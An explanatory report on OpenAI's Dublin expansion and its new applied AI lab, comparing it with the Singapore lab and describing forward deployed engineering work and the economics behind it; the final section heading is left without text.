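# OpenAI's 200 new jobs and applied AI lab in Dublin

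## What OpenAI announced, and how it came to be in Dublin

On 12 October 2026 OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, announced 200 more jobs in Ireland and a new applied AI lab at its European Union headquarters in Dublin. OpenAI uses the term "applied AI lab" for a local team that helps customers use the company's existing models and does not train new ones. It had announced its first such lab, in Singapore, in May. The 200 jobs are in addition to 250 that the company promised for Dublin in July. OpenAI had more than 120 employees in Ireland at the time of the October announcement, according to TechCentral.ie (2026), an Irish technology news site that appears to have printed the company's statement almost word for word.

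Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, marked the occasion with Micheál Martin, the Taoiseach (Ireland's head of government), and Michael Lohan, chief executive of IDA Ireland, the state agency that attracts and supports foreign investment. IDA Ireland supported the expansion. For the lab, OpenAI is hiring forward deployed engineers, who work directly with customers to build and run applications on OpenAI's models. It is also hiring solutions engineers, who design how products would fit into customers' systems, and privacy engineers, who build safeguards for personal data. Outside the lab, it is hiring in sales and in user operations, which is roughly customer support.

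Martin called the investment "a vote of confidence in the strength of our people, economy and ecosystem" in a statement quoted in The Irish Times' *OpenAI to create 200 jobs in Dublin*. The date suited the government because Dublin hosted the International AI Summit two days later, and Ireland held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where member states' ministers meet, until the end of December. Stan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab* that the timing was deliberate and that Martin tied the announcement to both the summit and the presidency.

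Ireland also depends unusually heavily on foreign multinationals like OpenAI. They employ about 11 per cent of Irish workers, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to triple workforce at Dublin European headquarters to 350*, and Microsoft, Google's owner Alphabet and Facebook's owner Meta all have their European headquarters in Dublin. Some of the large technology firms have been cutting jobs there, and the government has named AI as a priority for new investment.

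### The office of 2023

OpenAI registered an Irish company, OpenAI Ireland Limited, before it had an office in Ireland. The company's *Abridged Financial Statements* give the registration date as 24 March 2023. A few months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, toured Europe to look for an office location. Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups, listed the stops as Spain, France, Poland, Germany and the UK. OpenAI chose Ireland, which was not on that list. The registration suggests that Dublin was a candidate before the tour began, though registering a company costs little and does not commit it to much.

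OpenAI announced its Dublin office on 14 September 2023. It would be the company's third office, after San Francisco and London, and its first in the EU. *OpenAI launches office in Dublin with nine job listings* (Tong, 2023) listed nine vacancies. An earlier version of the story, Reuters' *OpenAI launches office in Dublin with numerous job listings*, listed only three, including one for a payroll specialist. *OpenAI realizes that engaging with Europe, rather than threatening it* (Meyer, 2023) listed five of the nine: a senior lawyer for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, a policy lead for Ireland, a manager for privacy programmes, a privacy software engineer and a media relations lead. Most of these jobs involve dealing with regulators, politicians and the press. OpenAI said it would also hire in sales, operations and security engineering, but the vacancies Meyer picked out fit his view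 that the company had decided to engage with European rule-makers after Altman briefly threatened that spring to leave the EU over its AI law.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave Tong broader reasons. He said Dublin had workers who already knew the culture of companies like Meta and Google, and was a good place from which to deal with Europe on regulation and business. Kwon also said tax played no part because OpenAI was not profitable. His answer addresses the company's 2023 tax bill, but not what it expected to owe later.

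### When Dublin became the headquarters

In October 2026 Friar spoke of the time "since we opened our EU headquarters in Dublin three years ago". But in 2023 Kwon had told Reuters that Dublin would not be the European headquarters and that no executive would run the office, at least not yet.

The accounts conflicted from the first day. The Irish Times' *OpenAI to set up Dublin office before year-end* (2023), which also drew on an interview with Kwon, reported that OpenAI would set up its European headquarters in the city. Another version of the Reuters story by Tong calls Dublin the company's "European base" and lacks Kwon's denial. OpenAI and IDA Ireland, which had the most reason to choose their words carefully, did not call Dublin a headquarters. OpenAI wrote of its "newest office", and IDA Ireland, which would have gained from the grander title, welcomed a "European presence". On balance,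 Kwon's denial seems to describe what opened in 2023 correctly.

OpenAI seems never to have announced that its Dublin office had become a headquarters. The firmest date is February 2024, when, as Stan reported, Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's single establishment in the EU. That status determines which country's data protection regulator takes the lead, but it does not require a company to call the office a headquarters. By May 2025 the press was using the label, and *OpenAI poised for growth in Ireland* (O'Brien, 2025) applied it retroactively, saying that the company had announced a European headquarters in September 2023. OpenAI itself appears to have first used the label in writing on 14 November 2025, when it referred to "our European HQ in Dublin" (OpenAI, 2025). The change therefore happened between September 2023 and November 2025, probably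 near the start of that period. Friar's figure of three years is right for the office but, on this evidence, too long for the headquarters.

The office was tiny for much of that time. OpenAI Ireland averaged three employees in 2023 and 17 in 2024, including directors.

### From 17 people to a warehouse on the quays

On 27 May 2025 Friar met Martin in Government Buildings, at OpenAI's request. The next day O'Brien quoted Friar as saying that the Dublin office "will get big over time" and that the city was a really good place for forward deployed engineers. Some 17 months later, that was the first job title listed for the new lab.

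In January 2026, Sanj Bhayro started in Dublin as OpenAI's head of sales for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. He had run the same region for the software firm Asana and had earlier worked at Salesforce and Google. The job could probably have gone to Paris, London or Munich, where OpenAI also had offices, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT developer OpenAI hires new sales chief for EMEA hub in Dublin*. A source close to IDA Ireland told the newspaper that the hire was significant for Ireland's standing as a place for AI investment. The Dublin office, which in 2023 was to have no executive in charge, now also had a head, Emma Redmond, a privacy lawyer who was among its first employees.

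OpenAI's plans for office space in Dublin grew quickly. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Seek More Office Space to Expand in Europe* (2025) cited a person familiar with the search as saying that OpenAI needed about as much space as its rival Anthropic, which wanted around 25,000 square feet. Two months later, The Irish Times' *OpenAI seeks new Dublin headquarters with space for over 400 workers* (2026) reported that OpenAI was seeking some 45,000 square feet, enough for more than 400 people, and had narrowed its choice to two buildings. On 27 July 2026, OpenAI announced that it had leased 88,000 square feet in one of them, the Tropical Fruit Warehouse on Sir John Rogerson's Quay in the docklands.

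The 88,000 square feet seems to be the whole building. TikTok signed for all of it in August 2022, when the stated area was 85,000 square feet. It dropped its plan to expand there in September 2024. At the density implied by the February figures, 88,000 square feet would hold nearly 800 people, more than OpenAI has so far said it will employ in Dublin.

With the lease came the promise of 250 jobs over two years. IPUT's *OpenAI announces new EU HQ and 250 additional jobs in Ireland* (2026), published by the building's landlord, spread them across sales, engineering, user operations, human resources, finance, privacy, legal work, security and the running of the office. There was no mention of a lab. Eleven weeks later OpenAI added the lab and the further 200 posts. In the meantime the staff had been growing steadily, though from a very low base:

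| Date | Employees in Ireland | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 (average) | 3 | OpenAI Ireland |
| 2024 (average) | 17 | OpenAI Ireland |
| November 2025 | more than 50 | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | 60 | The Irish Times |
| July 2026 | more than 100 | IPUT |
| October 2026 | more than 120 | TechCentral.ie |

The first two rows come from audited accounts. The others are the company's own round numbers, and not all of them agree with later reporting. The Irish Times' *Ireland’s AI power list* (2026), published on 4 December, put the staff at fewer than 50 at the beginning of the year. Even so, the number of staff roughly doubled between February and October.

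OpenAI was talking to the government throughout. Derek Nolan, a former Labour member of the Irish parliament, now leads its policy and partnerships work in Ireland and the Nordic countries. His job is a broader version of one of the posts on the 2023 list. In 2026 Nolan arranged meetings for Martin and for Jack Chambers, the minister for public expenditure, at the company's offices in San Francisco. They discussed OpenAI's plans for Ireland and the regulation of AI.

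### How many people in Ireland use ChatGPT

OpenAI attributes its growth in Dublin to demand, mostly from across Europe, but it also cites Irish usage. In November 2025 it said over one million people in Ireland used ChatGPT every week. By the October 2026 summit, the figure was more than 2.5 million, out of 1.2 billion worldwide, according to The Irish Times' *AI companies should ‘sell solutions’ rather than ‘fear’, conference hears* (2026).

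Use probably grew by less than the two and a half times in eleven months that the two numbers suggest. At the meeting in May 2025, Friar told Martin that 28 per cent of Ireland's population used ChatGPT weekly, according to government records described in The Irish Times' *Fewer Irish people using ChatGPT than in other countries, OpenAI told Taoiseach* (2026). Ireland has about five and a half million people, so that was already around one and a half million users, half a year before OpenAI was saying "over one million". The company was still using "over 1 million" in July 2026, so the figure looks like a minimum that nobody had updated. A rise from one and a half million to two and a half million is the safer estimate.

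Even that is a large change. It would put weekly use at around 45 per cent of the population, close to the 50 per cent that Friar gave in 2025 for the best countries. OpenAI did not name those countries when the newspaper asked. All of these figures appear to come from OpenAI, which has not explained how it counts a user in Ireland.

### Since October, and what is still missing

OpenAI said it would occupy the Tropical Fruit Warehouse from December 2026. In July, the landlord had hoped to welcome the company in late autumn. By 4 December, no reports had appeared of staff moving in.

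OpenAI has appointed Elke Karskens, who had led its international marketing, to the new post of managing director for the UK, Ireland and Northern Europe. Karskens will work from London, according to ITPro's *The UK has the talent, ambition, and entrepreneurial energy*. The executive responsible for Ireland will therefore be based outside the EU, although OpenAI's EU headquarters is in Dublin. OpenAI has also taken a building in London for more than 500 staff, due to open in 2027, and has announced plans to put its largest research hub outside the United States in the UK. Dublin's role is sales, support, compliance with European law and, with the lab, building applications for customers.

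OpenAI has disclosed very little about the lab. It gave no investment figure, whereas in Singapore it committed 300 million Singapore dollars (about 235 million US dollars). It did not say how many of the 200 new employees will work in the lab, or when the lab will open; the December date is for the building. It also named no first customers, although in July it named Irish businesses that already use its products, including the retailer Lenehans Hardware and the software company Tines. Neither OpenAI nor IDA Ireland appears to have provided any of these details since.

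## What an applied AI lab is

OpenAI seems never to have published a definition of "applied AI lab", so its meaning has to be inferred from how the company uses the term. OpenAI gave its fullest explanation in May 2026, when it announced the Singapore lab. It wrote that in practice the lab meant more than 200 technical jobs in Singapore, and that Singapore would become one of its global hubs for forward deployed engineers (OpenAI, 2026). The explanation covers only staff and their work for customers, and does not mention new models. *OpenAI creates 200 jobs, Applied AI Lab, in Dublin* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) carries the October statement on Dublin, which is shorter but describes the same kind of team.

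The word "applied" only partly indicates what an applied AI lab does. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits $300m to boost AI skills in Singapore* describes applied AI as fitting AI models into everyday work to make it more productive. OpenAI uses the word more loosely. In September 2026 it listed jobs on ChatGPT's Android app under a department named Applied AI Engineering. OpenAI's job advertisement *Manager, Applied AI Engineering (Startups)* uses the same name for a team that advises customers on turning experiments into working products. The labs in Singapore and Dublin are much closer to these advisers, who work with particular customers, than to the Android engineers, who make a product for every ChatGPT user.

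### Research lab, sales office or consultancy

An AI research lab develops models. Its staff choose the training data, run the training, and test and correct the results. OpenAI's nearest one to Dublin is in London, which the company said in February 2026 would become its largest research hub outside San Francisco. Around 30 researchers there were already contributing to its language model GPT-5.2 and its coding assistant Codex, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026). OpenAI said the London researchers would "own key components" of developing its most advanced models. Their work would cover training data, evaluation, reliability and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend).

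OpenAI's work in London goes into models that its customers everywhere can use, while Dublin's engineers will take those models as they are and build things for particular customers. The company calls its London research site a hub and uses "lab" for the places where it helps customers. London also recruits from a different pool. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said pay there would be "very competitive" with that of Google DeepMind, which employs around 2,000 people in the UK. City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles* added that OpenAI would not say how many people it would hire in London or how much it would spend.

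The difference from a sales office is less sharp. Salespeople persuade a business to pay for OpenAI's models, and the lab's engineers make the models do something useful there. In Singapore, OpenAI set up the lab in addition to a regional commercial office it had opened in 2024, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plants its first overseas applied-AI lab in Singapore*. In Dublin, the lab and the sales staff will share a building. But the engineers' work also helps sales, because a customer that runs part of its business on an application they built will presumably keep paying for the model it relies on. Another OpenAI job advertisement, *Technical Deployment Lead, Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)*, places forward deployed engineers where product development, engineering, research and "go-to-market" (sales and marketing) meet.

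The closest comparison is a consultancy, and OpenAI now controls a business very like one. On 11 May 2026, nine days before the signing in Singapore, OpenAI (2026) launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, a separate business in which it holds the majority. The company started with more than $4 billion, and its investors include the consultancies McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company. OpenAI also agreed to buy Tomoro, an AI consulting firm that has worked for Tesco and Virgin Atlantic. The purchase would bring in about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. A typical project begins with a study of where AI would be most valuable to the customer. The customer's managers and the engineers then pick a few tasks, and the engineers build, test and install systems that connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data and controls.

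The Deployment Company's engineers have the same job title as those in the labs, and much of the work is probably the same too. The main difference is whom the engineers answer to. An independent consultancy can recommend any supplier's technology and charges for its people's time. The lab's engineers work for OpenAI, on OpenAI's models, and neither lab announcement mentions whether customers pay for them. They may also be able to report back more directly to the people who make the products. In the San Francisco advertisement, OpenAI wrote that its forward deployed engineers turn what they learn from customers into software and "repeatable patterns", so work for one customer can help others. This does not clearly distinguish them from the Deployment Company, which OpenAI describes as an extension of itself, in close contact with its research and product teams. OpenAI does not appear to have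 explained how the Dublin lab and the Deployment Company will divide European customers between them.

### The Singapore lab

The lab in Singapore is the only detailed precedent. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI signed its first memorandum of understanding with the Singapore government, through the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. The memorandum, a statement of both sides' intentions that is usually not a binding contract, set up a programme called OpenAI for Singapore.

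The lab is at the centre of that programme. Its engineers will support the government's "AI Missions", national priorities that the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, announced in February. The memorandum names four areas: public services, finance, healthcare and digital infrastructure. OpenAI will also run a bootcamp to train mid-career software engineers as forward deployed engineers. Outside the lab, the programme includes workshops for teachers, access to Codex for technology workers, help for start-ups and small businesses, and applications to improve how citizens deal with public services.

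OpenAI and the ministry both attach OpenAI's commitment of more than S$300 million to the whole partnership, so the lab's share is unknown. Some reports, including The Straits Times' *Tech giants that have set up AI facilities, labs in S'pore*, instead state that OpenAI committed the money to establish the lab. Neither side gave a period for the spending, and OpenAI did not separate running costs from investment in buildings and equipment. In July, Cher (2026), in *OpenAI grapples with surging startup demand in Apac*, gave the figure as US$300 million, which would be over a quarter more. This is probably a currency error, since neither side seems to have announced an increase.

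Salaries alone could account for much of the money. A recruiter quoted in *The hottest new AI job* (Lee, 2026) said a mid-career forward deployed engineer in Singapore earns at least S$120,000 a year, and the American cloud company Databricks was advertising at least S$20,700 a month. At those rates, basic pay for 200 engineers would cost between S$24 million and S$50 million a year, and the higher figure would use up the S$300 million in six years. This is a rough calculation, and OpenAI will not hire all 200 at once, but the commitment could be little more than a plan to employ these people for several years.

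The sources also count the jobs differently. OpenAI wrote that it would "create" more than 200 technical roles, which suggests new posts. The ministry wrote of expanding a team to more than 200, which would include anyone already there. Lee wrote that OpenAI planned to hire or train 200 engineers, which might include people who finished the bootcamp but went to work elsewhere. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pledges over $300m to boost Singapore's AI ecosystem* (2026) described the roles as focused on developing frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, but neither OpenAI's announcement nor the ministry's supports that.

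There has been little visible progress since May. Lee interviewed an OpenAI forward deployed engineer, Sharan Thangavel, in June, so OpenAI had at least one person doing the job by then. In July, Cher reported that OpenAI's start-ups team for the Asia-Pacific region had more than ten members and was growing, but the 200 roles were still due "in the next few years". In September, OpenAI and Grab, a Southeast Asian ride-hailing and delivery company, launched AI training for 30,000 drivers, couriers and merchants over two years, starting in Singapore, but this doesn't show whether the lab has progressed.

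The Next Web suggested in May watching for the first named government projects. OpenAI seems to have named none so far, and it has not published a headcount for the Singapore lab. The lab's opening date is also uncertain. Stan wrote in October that it "opened" in May, but that was when OpenAI signed the memorandum and announced the lab, without saying which premises it would occupy.

### Singapore and Dublin compared

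OpenAI gave Dublin far fewer terms than Singapore:

| | Singapore | Dublin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | More than S$300 million, for the whole partnership | Not stated |
| Roles | More than 200, all technical | 200 more jobs, technical and non-technical |
| Share of roles in the lab | Apparently all | Not stated |
| Government partner | Ministry of Digital Development and Information | None named for the lab; IDA Ireland supports the expansion |
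| Sectors | Public services, finance, healthcare, digital infrastructure | Not stated |
| Timetable | "Over the next few years" | Not stated for the lab or the 200 jobs |

The figure of 200 in both columns makes the labs look more alike than they are. Dublin's 200 jobs include sales and user operations, and OpenAI said only that they include "roles to support" the lab. The lab could therefore be much smaller than Singapore's. OpenAI also gave no timetable, though in July it gave itself two years to fill the earlier 250 posts.

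The Dublin lab's lack of a government partner may matter more than its lack of an investment figure. Singapore's government is a customer as well as a host, and The Next Web called it the Singapore lab's most significant single customer and partner. IDA Ireland's role is to support OpenAI as an investor in Ireland, not to buy its software. OpenAI's partnership with Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment is for a programme that trains small firms. No Irish department has a stated role in the Dublin lab, so its engineers will presumably depend mostly on private customers.

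Many of those customers will probably be outside Ireland. According to the October statement, the investment is meant to help "European businesses" use AI, although Friar spoke of Irish ones in the same statement. Singapore's lab also has both a national and a regional role. The Next Web judged that Singapore was too small a market to justify a 200-person lab commercially, and expected its engineers to serve customers in Indonesia, Vietnam and elsewhere in the region. Ireland has a slightly smaller population than Singapore, so the same reasoning applies to a large lab in Dublin.

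### Whether Dublin's lab is the second

Stan called the Dublin lab "the second of its kind", counting Singapore's as the first. OpenAI did not number the Dublin lab in its October statement. In May, it described Singapore's as its first applied AI lab outside the United States, which suggests that it already had one in the United States.

No American team seems to be called an applied AI lab, but OpenAI has American teams that do similar work. They include the forward deployed engineers in San Francisco and the team that advises start-ups from San Francisco and Mountain View. In September OpenAI was advertising for an "Applied AI Architect" in New York, Seoul and Singapore. All three posts were in Technical Success, the same department as the start-ups team.

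OpenAI also appears to have announced no other applied AI lab between May and October 2026. Another lab would most likely come from a partnership with a national government, as the Singapore lab did, but such partnerships can involve much less. OpenAI's memorandum with Chile covers training for civil servants, advice on using AI in a ministry and help for start-ups. It includes no investment commitment, and the announcement doesn't mention a lab.

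On this evidence, Dublin's applied AI lab is the second outside the United States, whether or not OpenAI regards its American teams as a lab. Stan's broader claim holds only if a team must be called a lab to count as one. If the American teams count too, Dublin's lab is the third at best.

### Is it really a lab?

The names of the American teams are good evidence for the objection that "lab" is a flattering word for a deployment team. The engineers who do this work in San Francisco belong to an "org" or a "team", but OpenAI called it a lab when it took the work abroad and announced it with a government. The Next Web was sceptical of the label from the start and described the Singapore lab as a unit for deployment and partnerships.

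Other companies use such names just as freely. Singapore has more than 70 AI "centres of excellence", according to The Straits Times. In May 2026, the month of OpenAI's announcement, the chipmaker Nvidia said it would set up a conventional research lab there to work on robots and autonomous vehicles. Temus, a digital services firm, opened what it called a foundry, for which it is hiring and training 50 AI specialists to help companies use AI. OpenAI's lab is more like Temus's foundry than Nvidia's lab.

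The best reply is that fitting models to real organisations is difficult technical work, and that nobody knows beforehand what will succeed. OpenAI told AsiaOne that the Singapore lab would build "production-grade AI systems for complex workflows where the answer is not obvious upfront". "Production-grade" means reliable enough for a business to use every day. Engineers have to connect a general model to a particular bank's records, rules and software, decide what it may do without a person's approval, and test whether it makes too many mistakes. What works at one bank may fail at another. Lee reported that such projects take six weeks to six months, depending on their complexity.

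This reply is right that the work is difficult, but difficulty does not make it research, since plenty of ordinary engineering has uncertain results. Research normally aims at knowledge that other people can use, and OpenAI has not said that the Dublin engineers will publish anything. Calling the office a lab would be more justified if their findings regularly changed OpenAI's products. The San Francisco advertisement suggests this can happen, but the company has not promised it for Dublin.

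Martin spoke of "applied AI research" in a statement quoted by The Irish Times, but OpenAI's statement, as TechCentral.ie printed it, does not use the word "research". It lists only engineering roles for the lab and describes the work as building and deploying applications. The Singapore documents support Martin's phrase slightly more, since OpenAI wrote there that forward deployed engineers work where research meets practical use. But the research partnerships in the Singapore memorandum are with the education sector and are not part of the lab. Martin's phrase is defensible if he meant experimenting with existing models to solve customers' problems, but nothing in the announcement indicates that OpenAI will do the kind of AI research in Dublin that it does in London.

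## What forward deployed, solutions and privacy engineers do

OpenAI named three kinds of engineer for the Dublin lab. Going by its job advertisements, only the forward deployed engineers spend most of their time building things for customers. Solutions engineers mainly handle the technical side of sales, and the privacy engineers OpenAI has been seeking in Dublin work on its own systems.

A forward deployed engineer is responsible for a customer's project from the first discussions until people use the result every day. In its London advertisement for the job, *Forward Deployed Engineer*, OpenAI asks for at least five years' experience and warns that the engineer may spend half the time travelling. Applicants must be able to write and review code themselves, deal with the customer's staff, and decide what to leave out when time runs short.

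OpenAI was advertising for forward deployed engineers in Dublin by September 2025, more than a year before it announced the lab, according to a job-board copy of *Forward deployed engineer*. It sought "founding" members of the team in another Dublin advertisement, *Forward Deployed Software Engineer*, which closed before the October announcement. In July 2026 it wanted a technical deployment lead there to plan projects and coordinate the engineers. Shortly before the announcement, OpenAI was listing vacancies for forward deployed engineers in Singapore, Seoul, Sydney and Tokyo, but none under that title in Dublin. The lab will probably enlarge a small existing team, and OpenAI seems to have had most of the hiring still to do in October.

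Solutions engineers usually meet the customer earlier, while it is deciding whether to buy. OpenAI's *Manager, Solutions Engineering* describes the Dublin manager of these engineers as a "Sales Engineering leader" who looks after the technical side of selling to "digital natives" (companies that started out online). The team sometimes gives technical support after the sale. OpenAI has begun to change the job title, and *Applied AI Architect, Digital Natives* advertises a solutions engineer job in Dublin under the newer name. The work is to find where AI could be valuable to a customer and design a secure system for it. OpenAI also wants a manager in Dublin for solutions engineers who specialise in cybersecurity.

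Privacy engineers in Dublin work on a team responsible for every OpenAI product and system that handles users' data, according to OpenAI's vacancy *Software Engineer, Privacy*. In San Francisco, according to OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Privacy Engineering*, the engineers keep track of what data the company holds and where, and build the controls on how long it keeps the data, who may see it and for what purpose. If a user deletes a conversation, for example, somebody has to make sure that the copies in other systems are deleted too. Dublin also had a vacancy for an engineer to work on lawful access. In the London version of that job, according to OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Privacy Engineering (Lawful Access)*, the engineer builds the internal tools that staff use to answer legal demands for users' data.

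This makes it odd that OpenAI placed privacy engineers inside the lab, because their work helps the company comply with European data protection law and would be needed even without a lab. OpenAI has not said whether the lab will have another kind of privacy engineer, who checks the applications it builds for customers, or whether it is counting some of its compliance staff as lab staff. In the second case, fewer people will be building applications than the lab's name suggests.

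### From Palantir to the AI companies

Palantir, an American company that makes data-analysis software, created the forward deployed role about two decades ago. Its engineers worked inside customers' organisations, where they both sold and developed the product, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers* (Barron's). Palantir turned some of the customer needs they noticed into features it could sell to everyone. Orosz (2025), in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*, adds that Palantir called these engineers "Deltas" and had more of them than ordinary software engineers until 2016. Orosz describes a forward deployed engineer as alternating between the customer's team and the company's own product team.

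AI companies kept this arrangement but had to add a lot of testing. Unlike conventional software, which does the same thing each time, a language model can answer one query well and a very similar one badly, so the engineer has to measure how often it is right on the customer's own material.

Barron's estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic had about 800 forward deployed engineers between them in mid-November 2026, most of whom had joined within the past year. The total is approximate because neither company publishes a number, and Barron's worked from LinkedIn profiles and from the firms that the two companies had bought. One of those firms was Northslope, which the OpenAI Deployment Company agreed to buy in July. After the purchase, the Deployment Company would have hundreds of these engineers, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

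### One engagement, step by step

OpenAI has outlined a typical project only for the Deployment Company, but its advertisement for the Dublin deployment lead, *Technical Deployment Lead, Forward Deployed Engineering*, covers much the same steps. The customer might, for example, be an insurer that wants to settle claims faster.

**Choosing the task.** The engineers follow a claim through the office and look for a step where AI could save time and a mistake would do little harm. They might choose summarising the file and drafting a decision. Before they build anything, they record how long the step takes now and how often staff get it wrong, so they can tell later whether the system helped. They agree with the insurer on what the system must achieve before it goes into use.

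**Getting access to data and systems.** The insurer's policies, letters and payment records are probably in different systems, and its security and legal staff will want to know what the model can read. The data may also be unreliable. In *The AI Race Is No Longer About Better Models*, Nuthalapati (2026) gives the example of a customer who appears three times under slightly different names, and argues that AI systems tend to use whatever data they find without checking it. Nuthalapati cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that through 2026 companies would abandon 60 per cent of AI projects that lacked suitable data. Although this is only a forecast, it fits the attention OpenAI gives to this step.

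**Building a prototype.** The engineers connect a model to a small part of the data and try it on some old claims. Claims handlers look at the results and point out unwritten rules that everyone in the office knows.

**Engineers write tests of quality**, which they call "evals". For the insurer, they could take several hundred old claims, ask experienced handlers for the right decision on each, and count how often the system's decision matches. They repeat the test after every change. A single percentage is rarely enough, because some errors matter more than others. For example, refusing a valid claim is worse than asking for a document the insurer already has.

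A project at the Spanish bank BBVA illustrates what an engineer can add at this point. BBVA's team had spent months building a tool to analyse credit risk on its own. An OpenAI engineer then proposed a different design, in which some AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) evaluated the output of others. The tool's accuracy rose from under 60 per cent to 80 per cent, according to 赵, in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report from July 2026.

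The figure is the customer's measurement, not OpenAI's, and comes from Fran Martínez López, BBVA's head of risk transformation. But BBVA is also a founding partner of the Deployment Company and has an interest in its success. Nobody independent seems to have checked the result, and the summary doesn't explain what counted as accurate. At 80 per cent accuracy, one answer in five is wrong. That may be good enough for a tool that helps an analyst, but it would be far too low for one that decides on loans by itself. The case is decent evidence that one experienced engineer can improve a stalled or mediocre project, but it doesn't show whether the bank made money from it.

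**Setting permissions and human checks.** The insurer now has to decide what the system may do without human approval. It could let the system request missing documents, require a person to approve every refusal, and give the system no access to payments. The test results should determine how broad these permissions are.

**Going live.** A few claims handlers would normally use the system first, and the rest would follow if it works. The Dublin deployment lead is responsible for preparing the customer's staff, measuring the results against the baseline and reporting them to the customer's executives. Because an OpenAI employee calculates the return on OpenAI's product, it would be sensible for the customer to calculate it too.

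**Handing over.** After the handover, someone at the insurer must be able to repair the system when a database changes or a new model behaves differently. OpenAI writes little about this step in its job advertisements, and in the Dublin one it measures success partly by whether its systems "become critical" to the customer's work. Emma Rowand, an analyst at Activant Capital, described the same aim to Barron's as a land grab in which "the land is operational dependency". An insurer that keeps its own copy of the tests is in a better position because it can use them to try a competitor's model.

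The engineers reuse what worked and tell the research and product teams where the models failed. OpenAI measures the Dublin lead's success partly by changes to its products.

The whole process can take much longer than the six weeks to six months that Lee reported from Singapore. According to 赵, Colin Jarvis, who runs OpenAI's own forward deployed programme, said it takes months to years, with one to five engineers in each customer's team.

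### What one engineer has to bring in

OpenAI earns money from businesses mainly through subscriptions and usage fees. A company that buys access to a capable model but cannot fit it into its work will use it little and pay little. Arnaud Fournier, the Deployment Company's chief technology officer, has said that the gap between what models can do and what people do with them has never been so large. He has a commercial interest in saying so, because his company sells engineers' services, but the complaint is common. Barron's cites a July 2025 MIT report in which about 95 per cent of companies had no return on their AI investments. The share is probably lower now, because the models have improved a great deal since then.

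OpenAI can recover the cost of an engineer by charging the customer a fee or by earning more as the customer uses its models more. It has not announced which it will do in Dublin. Before October, it advertised in San Francisco for a "Professional Services Commercial Lead", which suggests that it charges for at least some work of this kind.

The following example assumes that there is no fee:

| Item | Amount | Basis |
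| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer's pay | €250,000 a year | Assumption, from a job-board advertisement |
| Travel, employer's taxes, equipment and support | €100,000 a year | Assumption |
| Total cost | €350,000 a year | Sum of the two |
| Customers served | 2 a year | Assumption |
| Share of usage revenue left after running the models | 50 per cent | Assumption |
| Extra usage revenue needed to break even | €700,000 | €350,000 ÷ 0.5 |
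| Extra usage revenue needed from each customer | €350,000 | €700,000 ÷ 2 |

The assumed pay is the midpoint of the €220,000 to €280,000 range in the job-board copy of the 2025 Dublin advertisement. This is a weak source because job boards sometimes add their own estimates. The other assumptions are only meant to be plausible.

The revenue needed each year depends heavily on how long the customer stays. If each customer keeps using the application for three years, it needs to bring in only about €117,000 a year. A fee of €100,000 from each customer would reduce the usage revenue needed from €350,000 to €150,000. But a team of three engineers who spent a whole year with a single customer would need €2.1 million from it. In every case, only extra revenue counts, which excludes anything the customer would have spent on OpenAI's models anyway.

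These sums rule out most small firms. At an assumed €300 a year per ChatGPT subscription, a business would need nearly 1,200 subscriptions to reach €350,000, even if each cost OpenAI no more to serve than in the example. OpenAI unsurprisingly reserves its forward deployed engineers for what it calls its "most strategic customers".

### OpenAI's revenue and losses

OpenAI had annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carried a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI calculates this by adding its revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so it is not the amount the company took in during the past year.

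In September, some outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearly $70 billion. On 8 October, four days before the Dublin announcement, Mills (2026) put it $20 billion lower in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The higher figure seems to have come from investors who were trying to put OpenAI's revenue on the same basis as Anthropic's, including its treatment of sales through cloud providers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Revenue Run Rate Nears $50 Billion, Less Than Reported* (2026) attributes that explanation to the Financial Times.

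OpenAI is a long way from making a profit. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, so its costs were more than twice its revenue.

The Dublin lab makes almost no difference to these totals. Even at an overestimate of €350,000 each, the 200 new employees would cost €70 million a year, less than the roughly $118 million OpenAI lost on an average day in the third quarter. The cost of the engineers matters much less to OpenAI than whether they can persuade large companies to use its models far more.

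Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and now made up most of the total. He credited investments that the company had been making for some time, and Barron's gives the forward deployed engineers some of the credit. But OpenAI also released GPT-6 in September, to a good reception, and cut the prices of its latest models. Nobody has published figures that separate the effects of these causes.

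OpenAI had a record number of openings for forward deployed engineers in November, but its annualised revenue stayed roughly flat in October and November and ended nearly 20 per cent below its internal outlook. People familiar with the matter blamed the weak reception of a newer model, GPT-6.2. Two months is too short to judge projects that can last for years, but the quality of the latest model seems to affect revenue faster than the number of engineers does.

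### Whether the job will last

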